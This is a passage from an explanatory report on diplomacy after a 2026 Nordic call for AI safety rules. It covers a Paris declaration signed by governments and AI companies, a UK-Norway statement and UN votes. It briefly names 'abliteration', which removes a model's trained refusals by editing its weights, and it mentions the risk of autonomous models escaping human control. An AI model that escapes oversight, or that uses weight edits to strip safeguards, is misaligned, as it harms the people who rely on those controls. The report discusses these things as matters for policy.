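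The nuclear comparison that Støre likes is somewhat encouraging here. Ireland, whose prime minister signed the Call, began pressing the General Assembly for a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution on it in 1961. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963. In 1967 they presented identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature the following year. So a small country's proposal can become law even if the great powers first agree only to a hotline. But that took ten years, and the treaty placed heavier obligations on countries without nuclear weapons than on the two superpowers that drafted it, whereas the rules Stubb and Støre wanted would fall most heavily on American and Chinese companies.

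## October to early December 2026: what came of the initiative

On launch day Støre would not say who should take the Call forward, but his government was the first known to try. By 12 October it had begun work on a new strategy for AI and AI safety, and had met specialists and others in the sector to collect advice. Urke (2026), in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*, reported that the government would use the advice partly to follow up the Call. The declaration that governments and companies signed in Paris in November is the only other known step in these months with such an explicit link to the Call.

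The meeting let specialists give their views, which there had been no time for in September. Researchers were meanwhile warning of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats, two of the dangers that Stubb had mentioned to Politico but the Call leaves out. A strategy has to be more specific than a leaders' statement because agencies need to know which dangers to prepare for.

Norway asked the world for common standards before settling its own policy. That order is unusual but makes some sense, because a country with no leading developer can't design a testing regime alone, and much of Norway's law will come from the EU anyway. But Norwegians still disagreed about the basics. One headline on Urke's article carried a quote about how hard it is to know how much to regulate a technology, and another carried one about the risk that "we" end up even further behind.

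### The Paris declaration

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. The Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation, opened the same day. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, among the participants. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part.

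The French presidency published the result that evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a name easily confused with the September Call. The Dutch government's title, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is more convenient.

The list of countries grew overnight, as the Call's had. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations, and leaves the declaration open to others. The Dutch copy, published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies, and lists no civil society organisations; neither copy explains the changes.

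The first six countries on the Paris list had all endorsed the Call already, five at its launch and France two days later. But 15 of the Call's original 20 countries, including Germany, Australia, Singapore and Kenya, were not on the list by 10 November, and neither was the European Commission. Britain and Japan, which had not endorsed the Call in September, signed the Paris declaration. This brought its G7 supporters to four, compared with two for the Call at its launch.

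The larger difference is that companies signed too: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

In the opening paragraphs, the signatories credit five earlier efforts with having "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation": the Hiroshima process (the G7's work on AI since 2023), the companies' commitments at the Seoul summit, the AI meeting at Évian, the Security Council meeting of 23 September and the Call. This is the best documentary evidence that the Call affected later diplomacy, but it is fairly modest. A host usually mentions his guests' initiatives, and France itself had arranged the meetings at Évian and in the Security Council. Macron might well have held his meeting even if Stubb and Støre had not met for dinner in Rovaniemi.

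Set side by side, the two texts cover much of the same ground:

| What the signatories of the Call wanted | What the signatories in Paris agreed |
|---|---|
| Companies develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators sufficient access | Developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and build in ways to shut models down |
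| Governments and regional organisations coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure access to expertise in all regions | Policy makers, researchers and developers set up a common evaluation framework, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and share information on incidents and early signs of harm |
| UN members explore an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | The signatories see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help"; there is no new institution and no threshold |

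The companies accepted less on testing than the Call's signatories had asked for. The text they accepted drops the word "mandatory" and the requirement to test before release. Developers promise to support outside evaluation only where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Anthropic and OpenAI already had testing arrangements with the US government, so they could probably sign that sentence without changing their practices.

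A stronger sentence commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. What this requires depends on the country. The AI Act sets requirements for companies in the EU, but testing is voluntary in the United States, so the same promise obliges a developer there to do much less.

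The Paris text is better than the Call in one respect. Developers commit to shutdown mechanisms that also work during training and internal use, and the safety standards apply throughout a model's life. The Call asks for testing only before release, which would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. A shutdown mechanism would not have alerted OpenAI to the attack, but the company could at least have used one once it knew.

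The passages on incidents are also more practical than the Call's request for "shared reporting". The signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents and to share information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control and other warning signs. Companies could share this information with governments or each other, and governments could share it among themselves. Policy makers promise confidential channels for employees and others who report systemic risks. Their reports matter because a company may know about an incident for some time before any government does, as happened over the summer.

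The signatories also warn of misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of the risk that increasingly autonomous models escape human control. Developers acknowledge a further problem, "abliteration", which removes a model's trained refusals by altering its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try this. The Call contains nothing about open-weight models, which many of its signatories' companies and universities use.

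Countries without AI laboratories got less in Paris than the Call's signatories had wanted for them. The Paris signatories only recognise that existing networks can help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible". They name one network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the EU and nine countries, including the United States and Kenya, set up in 2024. A public repository of test methods would help a laboratory in Freetown or Nairobi, but the laboratory would still need computers and staff to run the tests.

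Little remains of the proposal for an international institution. The signatories intend to find out whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would be useful and what it might cover. They do not mention a role for the UN in it or any level of capability at which states should meet.

The French and Dutch copies include "verification" among the subjects on which participants saw an urgent need for results, but the word is missing from the same sentence in the Canadian copy. Carney's office seems to have published its copy about an hour before the Élysée did, so most likely somebody added the word late and Ottawa did not update its page. No evidence shows that Canada objected to it.

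The French safety organisation CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc noted that it, like the Call, sets no shared risk limits. Other safety organisations still thought it worth supporting, including LawZero, founded by Yoshua Bengio, and SaferAI, which is also French. A shutdown mechanism and a common way of reporting incidents are useful even before anyone has agreed on limits, so an organisation can support the declaration while agreeing with CeSIA's criticism.

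Dozens of countries joined a separate French declaration on protecting children from AI at the same forum. They included the United Arab Emirates, a signatory of the Call, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Participants were told that untested AI models should never reach children. That resembles the Call's demand for testing, but there is no known connection between the two texts. Governments may find it easier to sign a text about children than one about American industry's most valuable products.

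### Britain, Norway and Canada

Three days after the Paris meeting, Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, and Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, signed a statement in Oslo. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as extending a partnership that the two countries' prime ministers agreed in December 2024. It doesn't mention the Call, Stubb or the proposed institution. Its only connections to the Call are one shared initiator and some similar content.

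Two of its six areas of cooperation directly concern what Støre had asked for. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and AI Norway, its Norwegian counterpart for this purpose, will share testing and evaluation methods and knowledge of what advanced models can do. This gives Norway a small version of the access to expertise that the Call's signatories want for every region, and Norway will probably benefit from it sooner than from any global arrangement.

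The other area is international governance, where the ministers want to find ways for "UK and Norwegian initiatives" to reinforce cooperation in international bodies. They don't identify the initiatives, but the Norwegian one is very likely the Call, and the British one Andy Burnham's plan for the G20. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that London was again promoting that plan after the Paris meeting. If that reading is correct, Støre had found a way to get his ideas into the G20, where Norway has no seat of its own.

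The rest of the statement concerns computing infrastructure, defence, research and other emerging technologies. It includes joint work on military AI between a British task force and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI. None of these items follows from the Call. The ministers also say that the statement creates no rights or obligations and that the work depends on available resources.

Mark Carney returned to the subject at the November summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, which China hosted. *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (Euronews, 18 November 2026) reports that he cited biological hazards and dangers to the economy, democracy and human dignity. This list is broader than the Call's, which mentions only safety and security.

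Carney signed the Call, and his warning expresses the same concern, but there is no documented link between the two. He gave the warning nine days after signing the Paris declaration and still described global governance as lacking, so he evidently didn't think either text had filled the gap. In December, his government was still pressing for its own "technology stability" board.

### The institution at the UN

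No government is known to have put forward a draft resolution for the institution in the Call by early December, and there is no public trace of a working group, a proposed host or a budget. Officials may have discussed it privately, and ten weeks is a short time at the UN. But neither Norway nor Finland is known to have circulated a draft among other delegations, which would be the first formal step.

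Russia brought a draft on AI to the General Assembly that autumn. Its co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The draft has 13 points and leaves out military uses. One point is that states must respect human rights throughout the life cycle of an AI system. The legal news agency RAPSI reported that the draft supports the two existing bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

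In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every member state, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. The United States and the EU had objected. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant reports 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

The Russian-sponsored draft was not a follow-up to the Call and may have made one harder. Since the EU objected, the eight EU countries that signed the Call at its launch probably voted against the draft, even though they had asked UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms". Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western states of trying to obstruct the text and said its supporters wanted a digital future without dictates from certain countries and corporations. He was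 speaking for the sponsor, so his account of why 57 countries voted no is not neutral. Some may have objected more to Russia's leadership than to the wording.

Most resolutions pass with a simple majority of those voting for or against. With the same turnout as in this vote, a draft from Stubb and Støre would need 69 votes, and 26 countries had endorsed the Call. They would have to win over many governments that voted with Russia or abstained, and those governments would probably ask for more on computing power and training than the Call offers.

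China is competing for the same governments. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that China's "Xiong'an Vision", released in October, favours UN-centred regulation and more cooperation on open-source AI for developing countries. Mills also cites a finding by the UN's advisory body on AI that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives. China's proposal to work through the UN addresses that complaint far more directly than inviting a few countries to Paris does.

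Beijing was therefore closer to the Call than Washington was on the choice of forum, but it might not accept the rest. An institution that enables verification would need some information about unreleased Chinese models, and China's general preference for the UN doesn't commit it to allowing this. Beijing also signed neither the Call nor the Paris declaration.

### Washington from October to November

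In September Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. This was a sign that he took at least some of the dangers seriously. But intelligence agencies are used to keeping what they learn secret, and the Call's signatories wanted governments to share it.

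According to Reuters, Trump told reporters in early November, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bessent's participation in the Paris meeting a few days later fits that attitude. The administration was willing to listen publicly but did not sign.

On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The American objection in the Second Committee came within a week of that speech.

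These positions can be reconciled, because Trump had come to accept some precautions against a danger he had earlier dismissed, provided that his own government chose them. He was no closer to accepting international rules, which his science adviser had already rejected in the Security Council. None of his reported remarks refers to the Call, and there were more obvious influences on him, including the companies' own warnings and the talks with China.

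### A coalition without leverage?

Much of the criticism of the Call concerns its lack of power. In September, Malcolm Langford and Morten Goodwin pointed out that it bound nobody and could not steer an American company. The Paris declaration partly answers them. Seven weeks after the Call appeared, two of the leading American developers signed the declaration, which credits the Call, and accepted commitments on disclosure and shutdown.

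The reply is only partial because the companies signed what suited them. Altman and Amodei had been asking governments for common standards since June, so their signatures do not show that the Call put pressure on them. Google and Meta could stay away without visible consequences. If the signatories had leverage, a company would probably have accepted something it had previously resisted, and there is no known case of that.

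Goodwin was friendlier by October, when, according to Urke, he welcomed Norway's initiative for international control of AI. This is compatible with his earlier criticism, which mainly concerned the short run.

A second complaint, which Støre himself conceded, is that a coalition of smaller states cannot make up for the absence of the United States and China. Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation was more hopeful, suggesting that such coalitions and the great powers might eventually meet in the UN. His view has some support, since France, Britain and Japan were missing from the Call on 22 September but had all signed a text acknowledging it by 10 November.

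Macron has used this method before. In 2018 he launched another Paris Call, on security in cyberspace, which governments and companies could join. The United States stayed out at first and joined in 2021, under a different president. Leaving a text open can therefore allow the United States to join after a change of government, but many of those who wanted the new Call would say that AI does not allow that much time.

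The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, made roughly that objection on 24 September. It welcomed the leaders' calls at the UN for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, but thought the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions. It was commenting on the whole week and did not single out Stubb and Støre, but the criticism still applies to them, since ten weeks later nobody was visibly working on their institution.

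Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can already constrain the development and deployment of frontier models in ways that others can verify, report on and independently audit. If they are right, a lack of practical solutions does not excuse the vagueness of the third request, which owes more to politics than to technical obstacles. Auditors would still need a limit to check against, however, and governments had not agreed on one in New York or Paris.
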